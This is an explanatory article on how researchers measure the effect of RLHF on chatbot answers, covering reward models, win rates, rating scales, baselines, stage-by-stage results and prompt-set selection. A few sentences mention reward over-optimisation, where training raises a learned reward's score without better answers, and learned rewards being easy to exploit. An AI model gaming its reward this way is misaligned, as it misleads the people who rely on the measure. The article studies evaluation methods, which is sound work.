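# Measuring the effect of RLHF on response quality with prompt-based benchmarks

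## What RLHF changes and what the benchmarks try to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used versions of it since.

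Developers who apply RLHF generally report that it improved the model's answers. Their evidence usually comes from a prompt set, a fixed list of user requests. The model answers each request before and after RLHF, and a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better answer. The differences this test can detect depend on how RLHF changes the answers.

### One request through the pipeline

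Suppose a user types: "My tomato seedlings are tall and thin and keep falling over. What am I doing wrong? Keep it short."

A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the web. It may well continue the seedling question with another gardening question, or with the signature line of a forum post. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives a real example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", gave the correct name but went on to produce text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full course of later training, also gave the correct name, added the dates of the presidency, and stopped after two sentences.

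Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in fixing this. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built OpenAI's InstructGPT and described what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and used roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT. The resulting SFT model would answer the gardener.

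The SFT model then writes several answers to the seedling question, and a labeler ranks them. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

The developer trains a reward model on these pairs. This is a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number.

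In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in InstructGPT) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage, since the labelers' judgement affects it only through the reward model. SFT trains the model to reproduce one particular text word by word, whereas RLHF scores whole answers and also makes low-scoring ones less likely.

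### The two formulas

The reward model learns by minimising this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer the labeler preferred, b is the one the labeler rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score of a minus the score of b into the predicted probability that a labeler would choose a over b. The lower the predicted probability of the labeler's actual choice, the higher the loss. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred answer scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

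The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses being compared. Adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself as a measure of quality.

The language model then trains to maximise the average, over prompts and over its own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here y is an answer the model has just written, π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the SFT model gave to it. The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. If an answer is ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3 times β. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the SFT model. Averaged over answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler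 (KL) divergence, so most papers call the second term a KL penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labelers, and hard enough training can raise its score without improving the answers, which researchers call over-optimisation. The main version of InstructGPT also had a third term, which rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on some public language tests.

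Two later changes removed parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the same pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a starting model again as the reference point. AI feedback replaces the labelers with a language model that chooses between the answers, mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more and one from a strong model at under a cent, and offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a lot of bias. People often call all of these variants RLHF, so a statement that "RLHF improved the model" may describe a pipeline with no reinforcement learning or hardly any human involvement.

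### A comparison in place of an answer key

For some requests, a program can check the answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), JetBrains trained its coding model Mellum 2 using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades the responses, because every training prompt had an unambiguous check. This avoided the need for a reward model, which would have added noise. The developers of another model, *Motif 3* (2026), used preferences to train for document quality because no deterministic check could assess it reliably.

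The seedling question belongs with the documents because it has many good replies and no list of them exists. Lambert illustrates this with two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Readers can have an opinion, but they can't look up the answer.

A prompt-based benchmark has no answer key, so it relies on relative judgements. Two models answer every prompt in a set, and a judge compares each pair of answers. The evaluator then reports one model's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred that model's answer, with a tie counted as half a win. If the trained model wins on 110 prompts out of 200, ties on 30 and loses on 60, its win rate is (110 + 15)/200, or 62.5%. A model compared with its equal should have a win rate near 50%.

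Ouyang and colleagues compared pairs of responses, with labelers as judges and prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. They compared every model with their largest SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the range. Later benchmarks such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model, typically GPT-4, as the judge to save money. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard still compare pairs of responses.

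The win rate does not show how much better the preferred answer was, whether the rejected answer was dangerous, or why the judge chose as they did. For open-ended requests, the judge's reason is often what we most want to know.

### What "better" could mean

The first of two invented replies to the gardener is from the SFT model: "They need more light. Move them to your sunniest window or put a lamp just above them, and bury part of the stem when you repot."

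The RLHF model's response opens with "Don't worry, this is very common and easy to fix!" It gives the gardeners' term for such seedlings, "leggy," and then a list with bold headings: more light, a cooler room, a small fan to strengthen the stems, and watering every morning whether or not the soil is dry. It ends with an offer to draw up a repotting schedule.

Which reply is better depends on the criterion. The first is more correct, because the second's watering advice never lets the soil dry out, which tends to rot seedlings. The second is more complete, since it adds sound advice about temperature and the fan. The first follows instructions better, because the user asked for something short. Either could be considered better written, depending on whether the judge finds headings helpful or fussy. The second has a fair chance of being the reply people prefer, even with its bad watering advice.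 Lambert reports that average users often prefer longer, fuller answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy on a quick read.

A judge who has to name one winner must weigh these qualities against each other, and two careful judges may weigh them differently. Ouyang and colleagues collected separate judgments on some of them. Their labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and also answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the reply attempted the right task, whether it met any explicit constraint, and whether it made things up. Preference was still the main metric. Other people had written the prompts, so the labelers also had to guess what those people intended.

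Lambert gives a real pair of replies that differ in the same way as the invented pair, though less sharply. Two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one trained with SFT only and one with DPO on top, explain what RLHF is. The SFT version writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version writes a much longer reply with numbered points, bold headings, and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert considers the information similar and sees the increase in structure, formatting and length as the main change. This slightly undersells the longer reply, which explains that the system infers a reward function from pairwise comparisons. That step is central to the method, and the shorter reply omits it. A judge who preferred the DPO version might therefore have been rewarding substance or layout, and the vote wouldn't show which.

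Social scientists use the term "construct" for a quantity that cannot be measured directly, such as intelligence or the helpfulness of an answer. Researchers have to measure something else and argue that it stands in for the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs in this sense. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

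Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. For GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For an RLHF benchmark, the phenomenon is response quality, the task is answering the prompt set, the metric is the win rate, and the claim is that training made the model more helpful. The connections between these parts are all weaker than in GSM8K, because the prompts may not resemble what users ask, the judge may be responding to length, and "quality" may mean any of the five things above.

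Researchers can test the links by checking that two measures of the same construct agree (convergent validity) and that a measure does not track things it is not meant to measure (discriminant validity). A win rate that correlated as strongly with word count as with correctness would fail the second test. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often including those for alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness".

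### One stage among several

RLHF was the last step in the InstructGPT recipe, so a developer could compare the model immediately before and after it. Recipes in 2026 have more steps. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, sorts the training that follows the base model into three kinds: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes SFT, then reinforcement learning across many domains, then the training of twelve specialist models, which are finally distilled into one. In some pipelines RLHF is no longer a separate stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, describes human feedback as one signal in a reinforcement learning stage that also trains on reasoning and agentic tasks, so no two saved copies of such a model differ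 by RLHF alone.

Even where the training stages are separate, outside researchers need checkpoints from between them to measure each stage's effect, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) points out that closed vendors do not release these. Researchers therefore rely on a few open model families, especially the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 Instruct after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The DPO checkpoint made more factual claims that proved correct when checked than the SFT checkpoint did, and it also refused more often. Comparing only the finished model with the base model would have mixed these effects with those of the other stages.

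Results from even a clean before-and-after pair may not generalise. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how much each training stage narrows the range of continuations a model is likely to write when asked for a story. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced the measure by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

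The order of the training stages also matters. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, an earlier stage changes the data that the next one learns from. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested order directly. They trained small models on survey answers from opposing groups, then applied DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in both orders. Of all the sequences tried, DPO followed by GRPO made the models exaggerate the majority opinion in their training data least, and the reverse order made them exaggerate it more. The experiment measured opinions rather than answer quality, so it doesn't show how much order matters to helpfulness, but it does mean that the effect of RLHF depends partly on the model's earlier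 training.

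## Comparing a model with and without RLHF

Developers test whether RLHF improved a model's answers by comparing the model with one that did not go through RLHF. They choose the comparison model, and their choice affects the size of the measured effect and sometimes its direction. They usually choose the base model, the base model with a carefully written prompt, or the SFT model. A model given the same extra data and computing power but no preference signal would best isolate the effect of the preferences, but few developers train one.

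### InstructGPT against three opponents

Ouyang and colleagues ran the founding experiment for chat models of this kind, in which labelers judged answers to customers' prompts. The labelers prioritized helpfulness when they compared answers for training, but OpenAI told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The evaluation standard therefore differed somewhat from the one the reward model had learned.

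The labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. But GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often doesn't attempt the task. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 responds with three more story assignments. Preferring InstructGPT's story to that response is little evidence that the story is good.

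The researchers therefore also gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, a prefix that gets a base model to follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prefixes and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT's win rate against the prompted GPT-3 was 71% (±4), 14 points lower than against GPT-3 without the prefix, so prompting reduced the apparent benefit of SFT and RLHF together.

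Both figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, the paper's standard baseline, InstructGPT's win rate was 73.4% (±2). This figure comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF, but the paper's opening summary doesn't state which labelers, prompts or model sizes it covers. If the comparisons were independent, a margin of 2 points would require roughly 1,900 of them, compared with about 500 for each of the other two figures. The 73.4% therefore probably draws on more of the evaluation data.

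The choice of baseline matters even more for the public language tests on which RLHF lowered scores. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF only | RLHF plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions on a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
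| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the model trained with the released recipe, which mixed ordinary text prediction into RLHF. On SQuAD v2, that model is 4 points worse than GPT-3 but 2 points better than the SFT model, so whether the result counts as a loss or a gain depends on the baseline. On DROP, it is 12 points worse than GPT-3, but nearly all of that loss was already present in the SFT model. RLHF without the ordinary text lowered scores substantially from the SFT model's, most visibly in translation and on SQuAD v2. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its default did not reverse such losses.

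### From win rates to a rating scale

Gains in win rate are hard to compare because the same percentage-point gain changes the odds of winning more when the win rate is near 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the odds from 1 to about 1.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% increases them from 9 to 19.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, puts win rates on an even scale. It assigns each competitor a single rating, and the probability p that A beats B depends only on the gap D between their ratings:

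p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D = 400 · log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

The 400 is a convention from chess. Apart from the units, this formula is the same function σ used in the reward model's loss, and one unit of reward equals about 174 rating points.

| Win rate | Odds of winning | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 70 |
| 71% | 2.4 | 156 |
| 73.4% | 2.8 | 176 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 301 |

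A single score per model is enough only if the gaps between scores add up. If one model is 100 Elo points above a second, and the second is 50 above a third, the first should beat the third as often as a 150-point gap implies. InstructGPT's results can be used to test this because Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. The FLAN model had a win rate of 29.8% against the SFT baseline and the T0 model 26.8%, which puts them 149 and 175 points below it. InstructGPT was 176 points above the baseline, so it should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88%. In direct comparisons it won 78% and 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Both predictions are about 9 percentage points too high, roughly twice what sampling error would explain.

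Few-shot GPT-3 is also ranked in the wrong place. Its 71% result puts it 156 points below InstructGPT and therefore 20 points above the SFT model, yet the researchers found the SFT model better. A 20-point gap is within the margins of error, so this is weaker evidence than the FLAN and T0 results.

Ties could account for the FLAN and T0 results, since the labelers' instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. If the models were indistinguishable on 40% of the prompts and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly on the rest, the expected direct win rates would be 79% in both cases, almost exactly what the labelers produced. The figures may also come from different mixtures of prompts and labelers, and a model's strength surely varies with the kind of request. Whatever the cause, the ratings are useful for comparing the sizes of two improvements, but they can't replace a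 direct comparison between the two models.

### What else changed along with the preferences

Checkpoints from before and after RLHF usually differ in more than whether they were trained on preferences. InstructGPT is a good example because its developers published so much detail.

Part of InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT model may come from training on prompts more like those in the test. The SFT training set held 11,295 prompts written by labelers and only 1,430 from customers. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, as were the test prompts.

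One way to control for extra data is to continue SFT on the preferred answers and compare the result with preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its open models, makes this comparison for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In each preference pair, a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Continued SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Exposure to the chosen answers therefore cannot explain the gain, so the contrast with the rejected answers must have mattered. The tests were mostly mathematics, code and reasoning, so the result may not carry over to open-ended answers. The pairs were also based on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers, not on human judgement.

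RLHF also takes extra computing. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations per second, sustained for a day, is one petaflop/s-day), and the largest InstructGPT took 60. Reinforcement learning also started from a different model than the SFT baseline. The baseline went through the human-written answers 16 times, while the starting model went through them twice, with 10% ordinary text mixed in. The 73.4% therefore comes from comparing two training recipes that already differed before the reinforcement learning stage.

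The choice of checkpoint can also affect the comparison. A training run produces many versions of a model, and the one with the highest measured score probably scored well partly by chance. Ouyang and colleagues picked their SFT, FLAN and T0 models by reward-model score, and their final RLHF models by human ratings. Selecting the baselines by reward-model score probably made them stronger, since the researchers found that it predicted human preference better than the ordinary training measure did. But only the RLHF models had the benefit of being selected by human judgement, the same kind of measurement as the final test.

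The wording around a request can also change the result. A base model needs worked examples to answer reliably, and these also influence the layout of its answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, handles this by prompting each base model with three examples, both with and without their lists and bold type. Tuned models are similarly sensitive to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. If the evaluator uses a system prompt written for the RLHF model, the SFT model may lose for reasons unrelated to its training.

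Evaluation settings can affect a benchmark score more than a whole training stage does. *Olmo 3* reports a score of 16.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition for another company's model, Rnj-1 Instruct, tested with its recommended system prompt. The model's developers had reported 43.3. The *Olmo 3* evaluation did not let models run code in chat tasks, and Rnj-1 tends to write code whatever the request.

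Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and the best value differs between models. For the sample answers in their paper, Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 does badly at high temperatures. Using the same temperature for both models may put one of them at a disadvantage, while tuning it separately for each adds another round of selection. Reporting results at two or three temperatures would show whether the choice affects the comparison.

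RLHF also tends to change the length of answers, which influences many judges. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) follows common practice by reporting a raw win rate, a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for the difference, and the average length. The adjustment lowered the win rate of a DPO-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 70.4% to 66.9% and raised that of Llama 3 8B from 39.5% to 41.8%. The paper's baselines, labeled "SFT", are the public instruction-tuned releases of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which Meta and Google had already trained on preferences. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional preference training, although the label suggests that the starting models had none.

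### Vicuna and StableVicuna

When checkpoints differ in this many ways, a before-and-after comparison can also make RLHF look harmful. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model trained by SFT on conversations with ChatGPT, with StableVicuna 13B, which other developers had made by applying RLHF to Vicuna. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on the skills that the request called for, rather than picking an overall winner. The full test has 1,740 requests and covers twelve skills, and each request is assigned the three most relevant ones.

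| Skill | Vicuna (SFT) | StableVicuna (SFT and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Logical correctness | 2.52 | 2.61 |
| Logical efficiency | 2.61 | 2.65 |
| Factuality | 3.39 | 3.17 |
| Comprehension | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Insightfulness | 3.27 | 2.93 |
| Completeness | 3.70 | 3.39 |
| Readability | 4.86 | 4.57 |

StableVicuna did better on the three logical skills and worse on the other nine, including four that the table leaves out (common sense, awareness of its own limits, conciseness and harmlessness). Ye and colleagues suggest that the data used for RLHF was worse than the conversations used for SFT. This is plausible, since StableVicuna's developers used requests from three public collections and trained the reward model on another mixture. The experiment tested only one team's RLHF on one model, and the data changed along with the training method.

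The logical gains are also too small to trust. The paper's main results table gives Vicuna 13B 2.85 for logical efficiency, against 2.61 in the RLHF comparison, a difference six times the supposed gain from RLHF. For harmlessness, the two tables differ by 0.43. Some of the losses, such as those in completeness and insightfulness, are slightly larger than the differences between the tables for the same skills. *FLASK* does establish that a single preference score would have hidden the pattern.

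### Stage-by-stage results from open recipes

Developers of open models now often publish scores after each training stage, which answers some of these objections. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that applies eight stages to the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The developers put RLHF last to limit the model's exposure to a learned reward, which is the easiest kind of reward for a model to exploit.

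For RLHF, they took 75,815 requests from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and ignored its answers and labels during training. The model wrote its own answers and an openly available reward model scored them, with a penalty for overlong ones, so the process involved no new human judgements. They measured the effect with Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compared each answer with one from an old version of GPT-4.

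The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The creative writing gain is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the gains are similar on the rating scale, at 88 points for the hard prompts and 102 for creative writing. Scores on the other tests the developers monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. For example, a mathematics score fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and an instruction-following score rose from 80.0 to 80.7.

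This comparison is much better than comparing the base model with the finished one, because the starting checkpoint had already been through seven stages. But during training the developers tracked the reward model's score on Arena-Hard v2 prompts, the same prompts they used for the final result. If those scores influenced their decision to release the model from step 29, they selected the model partly on the test set. They had also tried other prompt sets, and a slightly different one, an unfiltered version of HH-RLHF, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The absence of side effects therefore applies only to the version they kept.

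Repeated measurements also give different scores. The released model scored 90.0 on AIME 2025 in the evaluation for the RLHF stage and 88.3 in another run. An earlier checkpoint has scores of both 71.1 and 73.4 on the science test GPQA. A change of a point or two between stages is therefore within the noise. Chang and colleagues warn that they did not run the same set of tests at every stage, and that a change spanning several stages can't be attributed to any one of them.

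The results also show how much the choice of comparison model matters. On creative writing, RLHF improved Amazon's model by 14 percentage points, but it still scored 7 points below the vendor's own finished model, which was built on the same base with a different training recipe and scored 60.3%.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that applying RLHF directly after SFT raised the Arena-Hard win rate of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by 18.2 points, to 89.9%. Coding scores also rose by more than 10 points, which seems odd for a stage that trains on general preferences. The paper attributes this to less wordy and repetitive output after RLHF. The reward model also gave low scores to answers that were cut off at the length limit, so the model learned to finish within it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of the available length, which is useful to users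 but differs from better judgement about what to write.

The same stage lowered the score on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as word limits, by 20.8 points to 45.5. A later stage that rewarded exact compliance raised it to 83.3 but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure aspects of a good answer, but the earlier RLHF stage would look like a large success to a developer who reported only Arena-Hard and a serious failure to one who reported only IFEval.

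The Allen Institute's results separate DPO from the reinforcement learning that followed it. These are the scores of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
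| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 27.5 points, and the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lowered it by almost 10. Comparing only the SFT model with the finished one would show a gain of 17.6 points and understate the effect of preference training by a third. On MATH, the same comparison would overstate that effect, because over a third of the total gain came after DPO.

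*Olmo 3* compares all four combinations of using or omitting DPO and RLVR (reinforcement learning with program-checked answers) on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The average scores were 70.1 with neither, 72.7 with DPO, 71.9 with RLVR and 74.1 with both. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, which suggests that its benefit largely survived the later stage. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference between 2.6 and 2.2 is too small to interpret. DPO did not help on every benchmark, and it slightly lowered the IFEval score both with and without RLVR.

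### What a clean ablation needs

An ablation removes one component of a system and keeps everything else fixed. For RLHF, that component is the preference signal, so the two models should start from the same checkpoint and receive the same prompts and a similar amount of training. One model learns from preferences, and the other continues SFT on good answers to those prompts. The comparison should also include the starting checkpoint, because continued SFT can make a model worse, as it did at the Allen Institute, and the RLHF model could then beat the SFT model without having improved on the checkpoint.

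The starting checkpoint should also be a good one, because preference training can look necessary only because nobody has put the same effort into the SFT data. *Stick to What You Know* describes an SFT method that rewrites the training answers to fit what the base model already knows. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model was trained this way, a higher share of its factual claims were correct than for the official checkpoints after SFT, DPO or RLVR.

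*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of training-data detection rather than RLHF, shows how closely two training runs can be matched. The researchers trained a treated and a control version of OLMo 2 through SFT, DPO and RLVR with the same fixed version of the training code and the same loss setting, and documented which stages ran on different graphics cards. An RLHF study could do the same, and should also repeat each run with several random seeds, because two runs of one recipe can produce models of different quality.

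The evaluator should select both models' checkpoints by the same rule and run the final test on prompts not used for that selection. The judge should compare the two models directly, because InstructGPT's figures show that win rates against a shared opponent can mispredict the direct result. The evaluator should fix the system prompt and sampling settings in advance and publish the answer lengths and the number of ties with the win rate. The evaluator should also test factual accuracy, exact instruction following and safety separately, to catch losses like those IFEval revealed in NVIDIA's model.

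This is expensive, because the control model costs about as much to train as the RLHF model and nobody intends to release it. None of the recipes above meets every condition. The Allen Institute's experiments come closest, but they used preferences constructed from model size and tested mostly questions with checkable answers. The comparison that produced the 73.4% figure for InstructGPT used human preferences and open-ended requests but had no matched control.

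## Choosing the prompts and deciding how many

Even if two models differ only in RLHF, the win rate between them depends on which prompts the evaluator uses. The prompt set is a sample from the much larger body of requests that users will make, called the target population. The sample can mislead because it contains the wrong kinds of request, or because it is too small to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces the error from chance but doesn't correct a poor mix of requests.

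### The mix of requests

Suppose an evaluator sorts the target population into kinds of request. The overall effect of RLHF is then

overall effect = s₁·e₁ + s₂·e₂ + … + sₖ·eₖ

where each s is the share of requests that are of one kind, and each e is the effect on that kind, for example the number of points by which the win rate exceeds 50%. The shares add up to 1. A prompt set has shares of its own, so two sets can give different results for the same pair of models without a mistake in either.

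*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. The table combines the real shares from that paper with invented effects for a model whose RLHF improved its writing and advice but made its code slightly worse. The last column shows an invented test set that is mostly coding.

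| Kind of request | Invented effect (points) | ChatGPT, mid-2024 | ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Coding-heavy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +15 | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Practical guidance | +12 | 29% | 29% | 10% |
| Seeking information | +2 | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Technical help | −5 | 12% | 5% | 60% |
| Everything else | 0 | 9% | 18% | 5% |
| Overall effect | | +8.6 | +7.3 | 0.0 |

RLHF raises this model's score by more than 7 points on prompts that reflect ChatGPT's use, but doesn't raise it on the coding-heavy test. The change in ChatGPT's traffic over one year is enough to change the measured gain by more than a point, even with both models unchanged.

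The finer categories are also useful for judging a prompt set. Over the whole period, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, general how-to advice 8.5%, computer programming 4.2% and mathematical calculation 3%. Games and role-play made up 0.4%. If RLHF raised the win rate on games and role-play by 40 points and did nothing else, the overall effect would be 0.16 points. (A user who asks the model to act as a tutor may well count under tutoring.)

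These shares describe one product, and Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, logged-out users, people under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of training. They suggest that the share of technical help fell partly because programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. They also cite an earlier Anthropic study in which 33% of work-related conversations with its model Claude were about programming, and attribute the difference partly to a different group of users. A developer therefore has to say which population a benchmark is meant to represent. The data also ends in mid-2025, so an evaluator in late 2026 shouldn't assume that the shares are unchanged.

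Prompt sets that researchers assemble without looking at usage often differ greatly from what users ask. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of their customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which dominate public language tests because they are easy to score, made up about 18%. They gave this mismatch as one reason why InstructGPT beat the models they had tuned on FLAN and T0. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds a similar mismatch within a single subject. Climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users in real conversations want structured explanations and broader knowledge they can apply.

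This kind of mismatch can affect how well a model performs after release. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that the further real prompts drift from the prompts a model was tuned on, the worse the model tends to do. The result is a correlation, and a language model judged performance.

### Whose prompts they are

People write prompts with a particular model in mind. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on a web page called the Playground. They wrote instructions because those models followed instructions, while customers of GPT-3, a base model, generally didn't write instructions.

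Ouyang and colleagues warned that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The researchers left the few-shot version of GPT-3 out of this test because the prompts already suited GPT-3.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 did not come from the phrasing of the prompts. It matters less for the comparison between the SFT model and the RLHF model, since both follow instructions. If anything, the Playground prompts favoured the SFT model, because those customers were using earlier models trained only by SFT. The RLHF model had an offsetting advantage because it was trained on far more prompts from the same source.

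Logs have a further bias that a second source of prompts may not remove. Someone whose request fails a few times is likely to stop making it, so a log mostly holds requests that an existing model could handle. When a model improves, people start making requests that they wouldn't have made before. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the long requests in its data partly to GPT-4 Turbo, which could read much longer inputs than earlier models. So a prompt set taken from an old model's users will contain few of the requests that a new model makes possible.

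### How the main sets came about

Four prompt sets account for much of the published evidence on open-ended answers, and their makers chose the prompts in very different ways.

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted to use requests that people had typed into a public demonstration of their model Alpaca, but the terms of use did not let them publish these. They combined five existing test sets instead:

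| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 |
| Open Assistant | 188 |
| Koala | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 |
| Vicuna | 80 |

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the Vicuna prompts alone cover eight categories, including role-play, counterfactual questions and rough numerical estimates.

To check the combination, Dubois and colleagues picked 200 real requests from the demonstration and measured eleven systems on both sets with the same simulated judges. The two sets of win rates agreed closely (r² = 0.97). But the systems ranged from an untuned 7-billion-parameter base model, with a win rate of 11%, to GPT-4, with 79%, and almost any reasonable set of prompts would rank those two correctly. The check therefore gives little evidence about whether the 805 prompts can correctly rank two versions of one model. The researchers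 had also removed unsafe requests and questions about the chatbot itself from the 200, and they describe the rest as relatively simple.

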